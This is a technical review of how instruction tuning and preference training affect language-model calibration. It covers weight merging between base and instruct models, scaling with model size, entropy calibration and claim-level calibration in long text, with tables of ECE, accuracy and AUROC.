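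Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH (23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench). They measured alignment with IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. They don't say how they extracted confidence, but their evaluation software scores multiple-choice questions by the probability of each option, so confidence is presumably the probability of the chosen option.

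On MMLU-Pro, the seven Gemma and Qwen base models had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for their instruct versions. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, by three percentage points at most.

The next table shows Gemma-3 12B as its weights move from the base model to the instruct model. The last row comes from a separate test in which Hu and colleagues went beyond the instruct model by adding 1.1 times the difference between the instruct and base weights to the base model. Mean confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, which may be slightly too high for the base model.

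| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Estimated mean confidence | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.447 | 0.194 |
| 0.2 | 0.439 | 0.125 | 0.564 | 0.266 |
| 0.4 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.311 | 0.749 | 0.482 |
| 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.816 | 0.671 |
| 0.9 | 0.414 | 0.430 | 0.844 | 0.762 |
| 1 (instruct) | 0.398 | 0.533 | 0.931 | 0.771 |
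| 1.1 | 0.384 | 0.548 | 0.932 | 0.754 |

Calibration worsens steadily up to λ = 0.9, with ECE rising by about 0.045 for each 0.1 increase in λ. Any sizable gain in instruction-following also brings more overconfidence, except near the instruct end, where IFEval accuracy rises faster than ECE.

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro is highest at λ = 0.4, but ECE is lowest in the base model. Choosing λ by accuracy alone would give a model with nine times the base model's ECE, though less than half the instruct model's. That model would also follow instructions only about half as often as the instruct model.

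### The jump at the instruct model

ECE rises by 0.103 over the last tenth of the path, from λ = 0.9 to the instruct model at λ = 1.0, compared with 0.035 from λ = 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.015 from λ = 1.0 to 1.1. Other models show the same jump, and in some it is much larger. In this table for MMLU-Pro, "best" means the merge with the highest accuracy, and the last column gives the share of the total rise in ECE that comes after λ = 0.9.

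| Model | Best λ | Accuracy: base, best, instruct | ECE: base, best, instruct | ECE at λ = 0.9 | Share after 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.4 | 0.424, 0.443, 0.398 | 0.024, 0.219, 0.533 | 0.430 | 20% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 0.494, 0.519, 0.478 | 0.037, 0.219, 0.478 | 0.341 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8 | 0.287, 0.294, 0.281 | 0.055, 0.152, 0.33 | 0.172 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.9 | 0.321, 0.378, 0.328 | 0.044, 0.267, 0.469 | 0.267 | 48% |
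| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 0.436, 0.458, 0.431 | 0.063, 0.192, 0.451 | 0.277 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.327, 0.377, 0.377 | 0.059, 0.064, 0.191 | 0.064 | 96% |

Llama's calibration hardly changes as the merged weights move from base to aligned, until the very end. At face value, the last tenth of the weight change causes nearly all the harm to calibration. This is the opposite of what the linear approximation predicts, and Hu and colleagues don't explain it.

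The cause may be the prompt rather than the weights. Hu and colleagues followed the prompting conventions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that normally formats questions for a chat model with that model's chat template. If the unmerged instruct models received a template and the merges received plain text, the last step changes both the weights and the prompt format. The template's effect could be large, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

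Other scores also jump in the last tenth of the merge, from 0.9 to 1. Llama's IFEval accuracy rises from 0.392 to 0.730. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, Gemma-3 12B's safety score rises from 58 to 86 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 58 to 83. It would be odd for three model families all to have a real threshold in the weights in that range, though it is possible. Giving every model the same prompt would show whether the threshold is real.

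Until someone does that, the steady rise up to λ = 0.9 is the more reliable part of the sweep. The instruct model may also have some of the calibration that merging seems to recover when it is given a plain prompt, and in Llama's case this could be nearly all of it.

### Do merges beat the straight line?

Hu and colleagues plot accuracy against ECE and draw a straight line between the base and instruct models. Their central claim is that the merged models lie above this line. The line is a sensible standard because a developer can do at least this well without merging. If a random 40% of questions go to the instruct model and the rest go to the base model, accuracy is 40% of the way from the base model's to the instruct model's. ECE is at most 40% of the way, since gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin when they have opposite signs.

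The claim holds up well for accuracy. At an ECE of 0.219, the line for Gemma-3 12B gives an accuracy of 0.414, and the merge reaches 0.443. The merge is more accurate than both the base and instruct models, so this result doesn't depend on the instruct model's suspicious ECE. Hu and colleagues chose the best λ on the test questions, which inflates the result a little, but the larger models' accuracy curves are smooth enough that neighbouring values of λ give nearly the same accuracy.

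The merges usually don't beat the base model on calibration, though. On MMLU-Pro, the most accurate merge of every Gemma and Qwen model in the table has a much higher ECE than its base model, even though the paper's conclusion describes the merges as dominating their parents. Choosing between the merge and the base model is still a trade-off. The merge is clearly better only than the instruct model, and only if instruction-following doesn't matter much.

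Most of the merges' advantage over the straight line disappears when the chart plots IFEval accuracy instead of MMLU-Pro accuracy. At λ = 0.2, Gemma-3 12B scores 0.266 on IFEval, while the line gives 0.308 at the same ECE. At λ = 0.6, it scores 0.482, compared with 0.519 on the line. The merges are clearly above the line only at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, where they recover the least calibration.

### Inflated confidence

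Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to inflated confidence. On GPQA, mean confidence was around 0.40 in the Gemma base models and over 0.90 in the instruct models, while accuracy changed little. They report mean confidence only for the base and instruct models, but adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate for the merges. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, this estimate is 0.39 for the base model, 0.62 for the merge at λ = 0.5 and 0.93 for the instruct model.

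The results on MMLU-Pro are similar. From base to instruct, Gemma-3 12B's estimated confidence rises by 0.48 and its accuracy falls by 0.03, so confidence accounts for about 95% of the increase in ECE. Past the instruct model, the further increase comes entirely from falling accuracy. At λ = 2, ECE reaches 0.672 even though estimated confidence has dropped to 0.79, because accuracy has fallen to 0.116.

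Temperature scaling, like merging, might correct inflated confidence. Hu and colleagues correctly object that it can't improve accuracy and needs labeled questions for each task, but they give no ECE for a rescaled instruct model. They also report no AUROC or Brier score, so it is unclear whether merging restores the base model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones or only lowers confidence in every answer.

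### Diversity and safety

On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model keeps producing distinct and useful responses to open-ended prompts, some merges of Gemma-3 12B also gave responses that were highly useful and more varied than the instruct model's. This fits the idea that post-training concentrates probability on fewer responses, but variety isn't a measure of calibration, because responses to these prompts aren't right or wrong.

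Safety behaviour worsened after merging. At λ = 0.9, the merged Gemma-3 12B had already lost about two thirds of the instruct model's improvement on ToxiGen, although a change of prompt could explain some of the loss. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is no more dangerous than the base model, which anyone can already download.

### What λ doesn't measure

A sweep over λ can't show which stage of post-training harmed calibration, because λ scales the changes from every stage together. At λ = 0.5, for example, the model has half the change from supervised fine-tuning and half the change from preference training.

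The merging weight λ does not correspond to training time. Training moves the weights along a curved path, while merging follows a straight line between the base and aligned weights, through models that never existed during training. ECE can therefore rise steadily along that line even if calibration was lost suddenly, either early or late in training.

Merging the checkpoints from before and after a single training stage would help isolate that stage's effect on calibration. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) merged checkpoints this way for RLHF, by averaging their weights. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension, than nearly all the other methods tested, but the study didn't measure calibration. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the published Tülu 3 checkpoints and measure ECE.

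### An outside test

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, come closest to a replication, though they did not use chat models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on competition mathematics with STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. They then merged each trained model with its starting model, varying the merging weight in steps of 0.2. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model judged its own answer.

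STaR clearly harmed calibration in only one of the six models, Qwen3 4B, so the other five offered little for merging to recover. The Qwen3 4B results were:

| λ | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.407 | 0.093 | 0.676 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.102 | 0.697 | 0.233 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.143 | 0.746 | 0.235 |
| 0.6 | 0.423 | 0.191 | 0.760 | 0.248 |
| 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.240 | 0.784 | 0.263 |
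| 1 (STaR) | 0.432 | 0.273 | 0.765 | 0.283 |

ECE rises steadily here too, without a jump at the end. But AUROC also improves over most of the path, so moving back towards the starting model lowers ECE but worsens discrimination. Temperature scaling cut the STaR model's ECE to 0.154. A merge matches that ECE at a λ of about 0.4, but its AUROC is 0.746, compared with 0.765 for temperature scaling.

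Yeom and colleagues' own method also trains the model to judge whether answers are right. It cut Llama 3 3B's ECE from 0.376 to 0.108. Merging the trained model with the starting model raised ECE again, to 0.237 at λ = 0.6 and 0.353 at λ = 0.2. Merging with an earlier model therefore improves calibration only when the earlier model was better calibrated.

### Other ways of merging

Two studies mix base and tuned weights by layer, but measure only diversity and quality. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After Alignment*, joined the lower layers of an aligned model to the upper layers of its base model. As they took more layers from the aligned model, the outputs generally became less varied in meaning, approaching the aligned model's level. The aligned Qwen 2.5 model did worse than its base model at translation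 and summarization, probably because they gave every model plain prompts without a chat template. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring selected layers to their pretrained weights recovers diversity, which suggests that the loss is concentrated in certain layers. It is unknown whether overconfidence is concentrated in the same layers.

Nobody appears to have published calibration results for merges of several chat models, but accuracy results give reason not to assume that such merges behave smoothly. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple average of two coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B had an average accuracy of 39.3% on six tasks, compared with 68.1% for the base model and 68.6% for a merge of the mathematics, coding and instruct versions.

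*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) merged four specialized versions of a small model that picks among given options instead of writing text. Averaging their weights kept 52% of the specialists' gains and raised general accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but adding up their full weight changes lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. Each merged model inherited the temperature of one of the original models. Anyone who merges chat models would probably need to fit a new temperature for each merge.

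## Whether larger models lose more or less calibration

Within a model family, larger models usually lose less calibration in post-training than smaller ones, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). This is mostly because larger models make fewer mistakes, not because post-training leaves them less confident. Size affects base models and aligned models differently, so its effect on each has to be examined separately before the losses can be compared.

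### Base models

Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a series of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so training data can't explain differences in calibration between sizes.

Calibration generally improved with size, but the amount of improvement depended on the test. When the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, all of them had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest did almost as well as the largest. When they predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, size made more difference to both accuracy and calibration. On MMLU, ECE fell steadily as size increased, although every model scored only slightly better than random guessing.

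On MMLU, the improvement came from lower confidence. If two models each get 26% of the questions right, one with a mean confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of at least 0.34, while one with a mean confidence of 0.30 can have an ECE as low as 0.04. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do. But the larger models may instead have had weaker arbitrary preferences for certain answer letters. An AUROC for each model size would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

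Training a model longer had much the same effect as making it larger. In checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, ECE on ordinary text soon leveled off at a low value while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy barely rose, but ECE kept falling until it rose at the last checkpoint.

Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement in semantic calibration, which measures confidence by how much sampled answers agree. Developers rarely publish enough about training to compare models by scale, so the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Among base models that answered without a chain of thought, accuracy and calibration error were unrelated.

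Both results can be true because the tests require different things of a model. To answer an MMLU question, a model must connect each option with its letter, and a small model may give one letter a high probability for reasons unrelated to the question. A short written answer is closer to ordinary text, on which even the smallest Pythia models were fairly well calibrated. The studies also covered different ranges of model size, and the semantic study's smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, so it couldn't detect an improvement below that size. The Wikipedia test is harder to reconcile with the semantic results because it also concerns facts. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same series of models.

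Size has little effect on the calibration of more recent base models, even on option letters. In the merging study by Hu and colleagues, the Gemma-3 base models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had ECEs of 0.07, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 on MMLU-Pro. The improvement in Pythia may therefore occur at an early stage, when models are still learning to use the format.

Some kinds of calibration keep improving with size, though slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures calibration error by comparing the uncertainty in the text a base model generates with its loss on human text. It finds that this error falls roughly as a power of model size. The exponent is about −0.10 for stories, so a model ten times as large still has 79% of the error. For programming solutions, the exponent is about −0.33, and the same increase in size leaves 47%.

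### Aligned models: accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence

Among aligned models, ECE can fall with size even if confidence doesn't change. If a small model has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.45, the gap between them makes its ECE at least 0.50. A larger model with the same mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.85 can have an ECE of 0.10.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, observed this pattern in stated confidence. Shen gave 11 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model had to choose an option and give a whole-number confidence score. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets, while accuracy rose with size in every model family.

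The table shows two of the three families, with mean confidence estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC estimated confidence | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.590 | 0.389 | 0.979 |
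| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.785 | 0.129 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.237 | 0.675 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.950 | 0.412 | 0.541 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.960 | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.933 |

From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy on ARC rises by 0.58 and estimated confidence by only 0.11, so ECE falls by 0.47. Between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, however, ECE rises, because accuracy increases by 0.085 and confidence by slightly more.

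The third family, Llama, follows the same pattern, but its smallest model gave a usable confidence score in only about 72% of its answers, which makes its figures harder to compare.

Confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better in larger models. AUROC was near 0.5 in the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and reached 0.655 on ARC in the largest Qwen model. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, and its confidence scores were about right on average (ECE 0.068) but almost useless for finding the mistakes (AUROC 0.509).

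Size also affects how easily one can correct stated confidence. Temperature scaling can move a stated probability towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model always states more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA this limit is 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283 after scaling. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to every score, lowered the ECE to 0.060. The limit mostly didn't apply to the larger models because they were right more than half the time.

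Nakkiran and colleagues' semantic results for overconfident instruct models fit the same account, since accuracy mattered mainly by limiting how large the calibration error could be. But neither study shows that post-training caused the high confidence, because Shen didn't test base models and the semantic comparison doesn't match models by size.

### The loss within one family

Measuring how the loss of calibration depends on size requires base and aligned versions of several models from the same family. Hu and colleagues compare such versions for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, and the September 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues does so for two sizes of Qwen3 on trivia questions. The table gives the change in calibration from the base to the aligned model.

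Neither study reports mean confidence for these questions, so the table again estimates it as accuracy plus ECE. This can overstate a base model's confidence by up to twice its ECE. The last column divides the aligned model's ECE by its error rate. The error rate is the ECE the model would have if its confidence in every answer were 100%.

| Model | Questions | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Estimated change in confidence | Aligned ECE as share of error rate |
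|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | MMLU-Pro | +0.03 | +0.59 | +0.62 | 77% |
| Gemma-3 4B | MMLU-Pro | +0.02 | +0.62 | +0.64 | 91% |
| Gemma-3 12B | MMLU-Pro | −0.03 | +0.51 | +0.48 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 27B | MMLU-Pro | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.43 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.27 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU-Pro | +0.01 | +0.43 | +0.43 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | +0.39 | +0.38 | 79% |
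| Qwen3 8B | Trivia | −0.08 | +0.36 | +0.28 | 64% |
| Qwen3 14B | Trivia | −0.08 | +0.31 | +0.23 | 66% |

In Gemma-3, larger models lose less calibration, from 4 billion parameters upwards. The base models are well calibrated, so their confidence rises with their accuracy, from about 0.30 at 4 billion parameters to 0.53 at 27 billion. Post-training raises the confidence of both models to about 0.95, which is a smaller increase for the larger one. Relative to their error rates, the two aligned models are about equally overconfident, at 91% and 92%, so the larger model loses less calibration mostly because it makes fewer mistakes.

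Calibration loss shows no steady trend with size in Qwen2.5. The smallest model loses the least calibration because its confidence after tuning is only about 0.61. The share in the last column rises with size, so by that measure the larger models are more overconfident.

In Gemma-3, the loss of calibration shrinks less with size on questions where size improves accuracy little, as it should if accuracy explains the shrinkage. From 4 to 27 billion parameters, the aligned models' accuracy on GPQA rises only from 0.29 to 0.36, and the increase in ECE hardly changes, from 0.56 to 0.52. On BBH, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the increase in ECE falls from 0.43 to 0.25. The results for Qwen2.5 are less consistent. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, its loss falls from 0.35 to 0.29 on BBH but more than doubles on GPQA, from 0.16 to 0.35, because tuning makes the larger model much more confident.

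The instruct models in the merging study may have received a different prompt from the base models, which could distort the size of the loss. But the merges at λ = 0.9, just short of the instruct models, also lose less calibration the larger the model. Their ECE is higher than the base model's by 0.50 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.41 in 12B and 0.30 in 27B.

### Confident errors and percentage changes

Huang and colleagues conclude from their two Qwen3 models that greater size doesn't reduce the harm from tuning. On PopQA, tuning multiplied the number of high-confidence errors by between 11 and 12 in both models, from 58 to 680 in the 8B model and from 72 to 812 in the 14B. The larger model made more of these errors because it gave more high-confidence answers. The share of those answers that were wrong was almost the same, 11% for the 8B model and 12% for the 14B.

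These counts come from the preprint's breakdown by data set, which conflicts with its main results on whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy. Both show a slightly smaller increase in ECE for the 14B model. People who rely on the larger model's most confident answers could therefore see more mistakes even though its ECE is lower. The two sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so the comparison is weak evidence about scale in general.

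*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) covers a wider range of sizes and ranks models by the percentage change after tuning in a variant of ECE that covers every option. Llama 3 8B changed more than Llama 3 70B on five of six sets of questions, and less on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. But percentage changes depend on the starting point. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is 100%, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is only 50%, though it adds more error. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that the 8B model lost more calibration in absolute terms.

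The task can matter much more than model size. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tuning improved the calibration of both Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and roughly halved the 7B model's ECE from 0.173. On MMLU-Pro, tuning raised the ECE of both models by about 0.4.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Larger models tend to lose less calibration on multiple-choice questions in absolute terms, at least above about 3 billion parameters. But there is no consistent sign that post-training leaves larger models less overconfident than smaller ones with the same error rate. The smaller absolute loss could also be partly due to developers using different data or training settings for different model sizes.

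A better test would train base models of several sizes from one family on the same SFT and preference data, then ask every model the same questions in the same prompt. It would also measure how far each model moved from its base, because the same β and learning rate may change small and large models by different amounts. The Tülu 3 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters could be used for a rough first test without new training.

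The analysis would also have to remove the effect of accuracy, for example by comparing only questions on which each base model had a confidence of about 0.60 and was right about 60% of the time. Suppose accuracy on these questions stays at 60% after tuning. If confidence rises to 0.95 in the small model and 0.80 in the large one, the large model has kept more of its calibration. If both reach 0.95, post-training has harmed them equally, and the large model's lower overall ECE comes from getting fewer questions wrong.

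## Calibration in long and open-ended text

Most measurements of calibration assume that an answer is either right or wrong. A biography usually contains both true and false statements, so it is unclear what a single confidence for the whole text should measure. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a person and seven are true. A confidence of 0.7 matches the share of true claims, but a reader can't use it to find the three false ones.

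The usual measures of confidence also fail on long text. Even after a correction for length, the probability of the whole text mixes the model's confidence in facts, such as a person's birthplace, with its confidence in routine words, such as "was born in". Semantic calibration relies on samples that give the same answer, but two biographies of the same person rarely make exactly the same claims.

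Researchers have studied calibration in long and open-ended text by measuring confidence in each factual claim, comparing a model's entropy with its log loss on human text, and counting the words that express certainty or doubt. Few have compared a base model with its aligned version, so there is much less evidence about how alignment affects calibration in such text than in short answers.

### Entropy and log loss

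*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, by Cao, Valiant and Liang, compares two averages. Entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model $\hat{p}$ gives to text it writes itself. Log loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to text from the human distribution $p^*$:

$$H = E_{y \sim \hat{p}}[-\ln \hat{p}(y)], \qquad L = E_{y \sim p^*}[-\ln \hat{p}(y)].$$

A model is entropy calibrated when its entropy $H$ equals its log loss $L$ on human text. This resembles ordinary calibration, with entropy in place of confidence and log loss in place of accuracy. Entropy is the log loss the model would have if human text followed the model's distribution, just as confidence is the accuracy it would have if the correct answers followed that distribution.

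If entropy is above log loss, the model is underconfident and its text is too random, while entropy below log loss means the text is too predictable. In samples from Qwen2.5 14B, high-entropy passages were incoherent, and low-entropy ones were repetitive or copied from the training data. Because entropy and log loss are averaged over all prompts before they are compared, too much entropy on some prompts can cancel too little on others.

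Base models have too much entropy because errors accumulate as they write. A model learns to predict the next token of human text, but when it generates text, its own tokens become the context. One odd token can produce a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next token more likely to be odd as well.

Cao and colleagues describe this with a simplified model. At each step there is a small probability $q$ of producing a token that appeared only once in training. After that, the entropy of every later step is higher by an amount $C$. The expected entropy at step $t$ is then roughly

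$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C.$$

If $q$ is 0.001 and $C$ is 2 nats, entropy is about 0.2 nats higher after 100 tokens, and it continues to rise.

More training data reduces $q$, but new rare tokens keep appearing. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, then $q$ is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, $q$ hardly falls as $m$ grows. Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 1 for Wikipedia articles and stories, and 1.5 for programming solutions. This difference would explain why the error shrinks slowly with model size for stories and faster for code.

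They then tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with any writing prompt or coding problem, and had it generate a continuation of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' log loss on the human continuation stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own continuations kept rising.

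By this measure, the base model is the badly calibrated one, and it is underconfident. This is consistent with the good results for base models on option letters, because choosing a letter takes a single step and errors can't accumulate.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, which reduced the calibration error. In the largest models, entropy fell too far, ending below log loss. Tuning also raised log loss, so the tuned models predicted human text less well than their base models. The paper shows the size of these changes only in plots. Within Qwen2.5, larger models had larger drops in entropy and larger rises in log loss, but this pattern did not hold across model families. Lowering a base model's temperature below 1 also reduced entropy and raised log loss.

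The rise in log loss narrows the gap between entropy and log loss. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 3.0 nats per token and a log loss of 2.5. If tuning moves both to 2.8, the entropy error falls from 0.5 to zero, but 0.3 of that drop comes from worse prediction. A smaller entropy error alone therefore does not show that tuning improved the model's probabilities.

Cao and colleagues prove that a model can in principle become entropy calibrated without a rise in log loss. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each possible token according to how uncertain the model would be about the text after it. The procedure isn't practical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

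Llama 3 was the exception, because instruction tuning appeared to increase its error. Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer configuration, since others had reported trouble with these models, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

Research on a related measure is also evidence against a real increase in Llama 3's entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared the branching factor of base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, equivalent to the number of equally likely ways to continue at each step. The paper concludes that alignment concentrates probability on fewer continuations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5, and that it drops from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some responses.

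However, these results do not entirely fit the account of accumulating errors. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that the branching factor of both Llama 3 70B and its instruct version shrank as their outputs got longer, whereas Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy grew. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different sampling settings, so entropy may not rise with length in every kind of text.

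Part of the drop in entropy seems to depend on how a response begins. When a base model received a short opening in the style of an aligned model, its branching factor fell quickly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* takes this as a sign that alignment mostly steers the model towards predictable continuations already available from pretraining. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) argues that fine-tuning redistributes uncertainty over a long response rather than simply removing it. However, it also found that fine-tuned models' responses varied less in meaning at the same entropy and length.

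A branching factor measures entropy without comparing it with log loss, so a lower one could mean better or worse calibration. Entropy calibration doesn't measure factual accuracy, because a model whose entropy matches its log loss could still write biographies full of false dates.

### Confidence in each claim

To measure calibration on facts, researchers split a text into separate claims and treat each one as a short answer. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LitCab*, do this in four steps:

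1. GPT-3.5 lists the individual claims in the text.
2. GPT-3.5 finds the passage that expresses each claim.
3. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in that passage becomes the confidence in the claim.
4. GPT-4 decides whether passages retrieved from Wikipedia support the claim.

Researchers can calculate ECE over claims instead of answers by giving each claim the confidence score of its passage. One weakness is that two claims from the same passage receive the same score, even if the model was much more confident in one than in the other.

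*LitCab* mainly presents a method for improving calibration, but its tests include a base model, LLaMA-13B, and a chat model made from it, Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B had supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared, without RLHF or DPO. The prompts for both models included solved examples.

| Task | Length of answer | ECE, LLaMA-13B | ECE, Vicuna-13B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Phrase | 0.123 | 0.204 | +0.081 |
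| SciQ | Phrase | 0.117 | 0.244 | +0.127 |
| TriviaQA | Phrase | 0.133 | 0.186 | +0.053 |
| TruthfulQA | Sentence | 0.121 | 0.200 | +0.079 |
| WikiQA | Sentence | 0.114 | 0.211 | +0.097 |
| Biographies | Paragraph | 0.128 | 0.229 | +0.101 |
| Wikipedia-style descriptions | Paragraph | 0.124 | 0.168 | +0.044 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | List | 0.291 | 0.268 | −0.023 |

Calibration worsened about as much on biographies as on short answers, so there is no sign here that tuning harms calibration more in longer text. The improvement on QAMPARI may not be real, because three of Vicuna's four scores on that task are identical to LLaMA-30B's, which suggests a copying error.

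Vicuna was probably overconfident on biographies, although the paper doesn't report its mean confidence. Its other scores imply that fewer than 40% of its claims were right. If it had been underconfident, its mean confidence would have been below 0.18, which is very low for the average probability a model gives to tokens in its own text.

On the Wikipedia-style descriptions, Vicuna had a higher ECE than LLaMA but nearly the same Brier score (0.227 versus 0.226). Among the more confident half of each model's claims, 82% of Vicuna's were correct, compared with 77% of LLaMA's. Better answers or better discrimination may therefore have offset the loss of calibration in the Brier score.

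Models make different claims in open-ended text, so their calibration is harder to compare there than on fixed questions. If tuning leads a model to include more dates and names, its claims become harder to get right, and its ECE can rise even if its confidence estimates for the same claims would be no worse. The test also covered only 183 people and 100 other topics. It gives some evidence that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration in long text, but it can't show the effect of preference training.

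Later studies of claims have mostly used aligned models alone. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven instruct models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. GPT-4o extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The paper compares several measures of confidence, including these three:

- Agreement is the share of additional responses to the same prompt that support the claim.
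- The probability of "True" comes from asking the model whether the claim is true.
- A rating is a number from 0 to 10 that the model states when asked about the claim.

The table gives ECE for biographies and for LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics.

| Model | Biographies: agreement | Biographies: "True" | Biographies: rating | LongFact: agreement | LongFact: "True" | LongFact: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
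| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.085 | 0.143 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.137 | 0.302 | 0.445 | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 | 0.293 | 0.415 | 0.063 | 0.161 | 0.035 |

Agreement was the most consistent measure. Ratings had the lowest ECE on LongFact for Llama and Qwen but were poorly calibrated on biographies. This would happen if the models gave nearly every claim a high rating and most LongFact claims were true. The AUROC values support that explanation, since Qwen's ratings scored only 0.63 on LongFact, compared with 0.82 for agreement.

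The good results for agreement depend on how one treats responses that don't mention a claim. Suppose three of ten responses support a claim, one contradicts it and six don't mention it. Counting the six as not supporting the claim gives a confidence of 0.30, while ignoring them gives 0.75. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, ignoring such responses raised ECE from 0.100 to 0.374. Evidently, a claim is more likely to be wrong when the model's other responses don't mention it.

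The same study shows that a single confidence score for a whole response can hide miscalibration in its individual claims. When Mistral 7B judged its claims with the full biography in view, the ECE was 0.248 for individual claims but only 0.083 for whole biographies. Averaging over a biography lets overconfidence in some claims cancel underconfidence in others.

A more recent study follows claim-level calibration through several stages of training, though not from a base model. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, call their starting point a "base LLM", but it is Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its ECE was 0.162 on FactBench, 0.158 on LongFact and 0.124 on biographies. They trained it to list its claims and state a confidence for each. These are the results for biographies:

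| Stage | Share of claims that are right | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the new format | 0.515 | 0.361 | 0.876 |
| Reinforcement learning for relevant, checkable claims | 0.492 | 0.438 | 0.930 |
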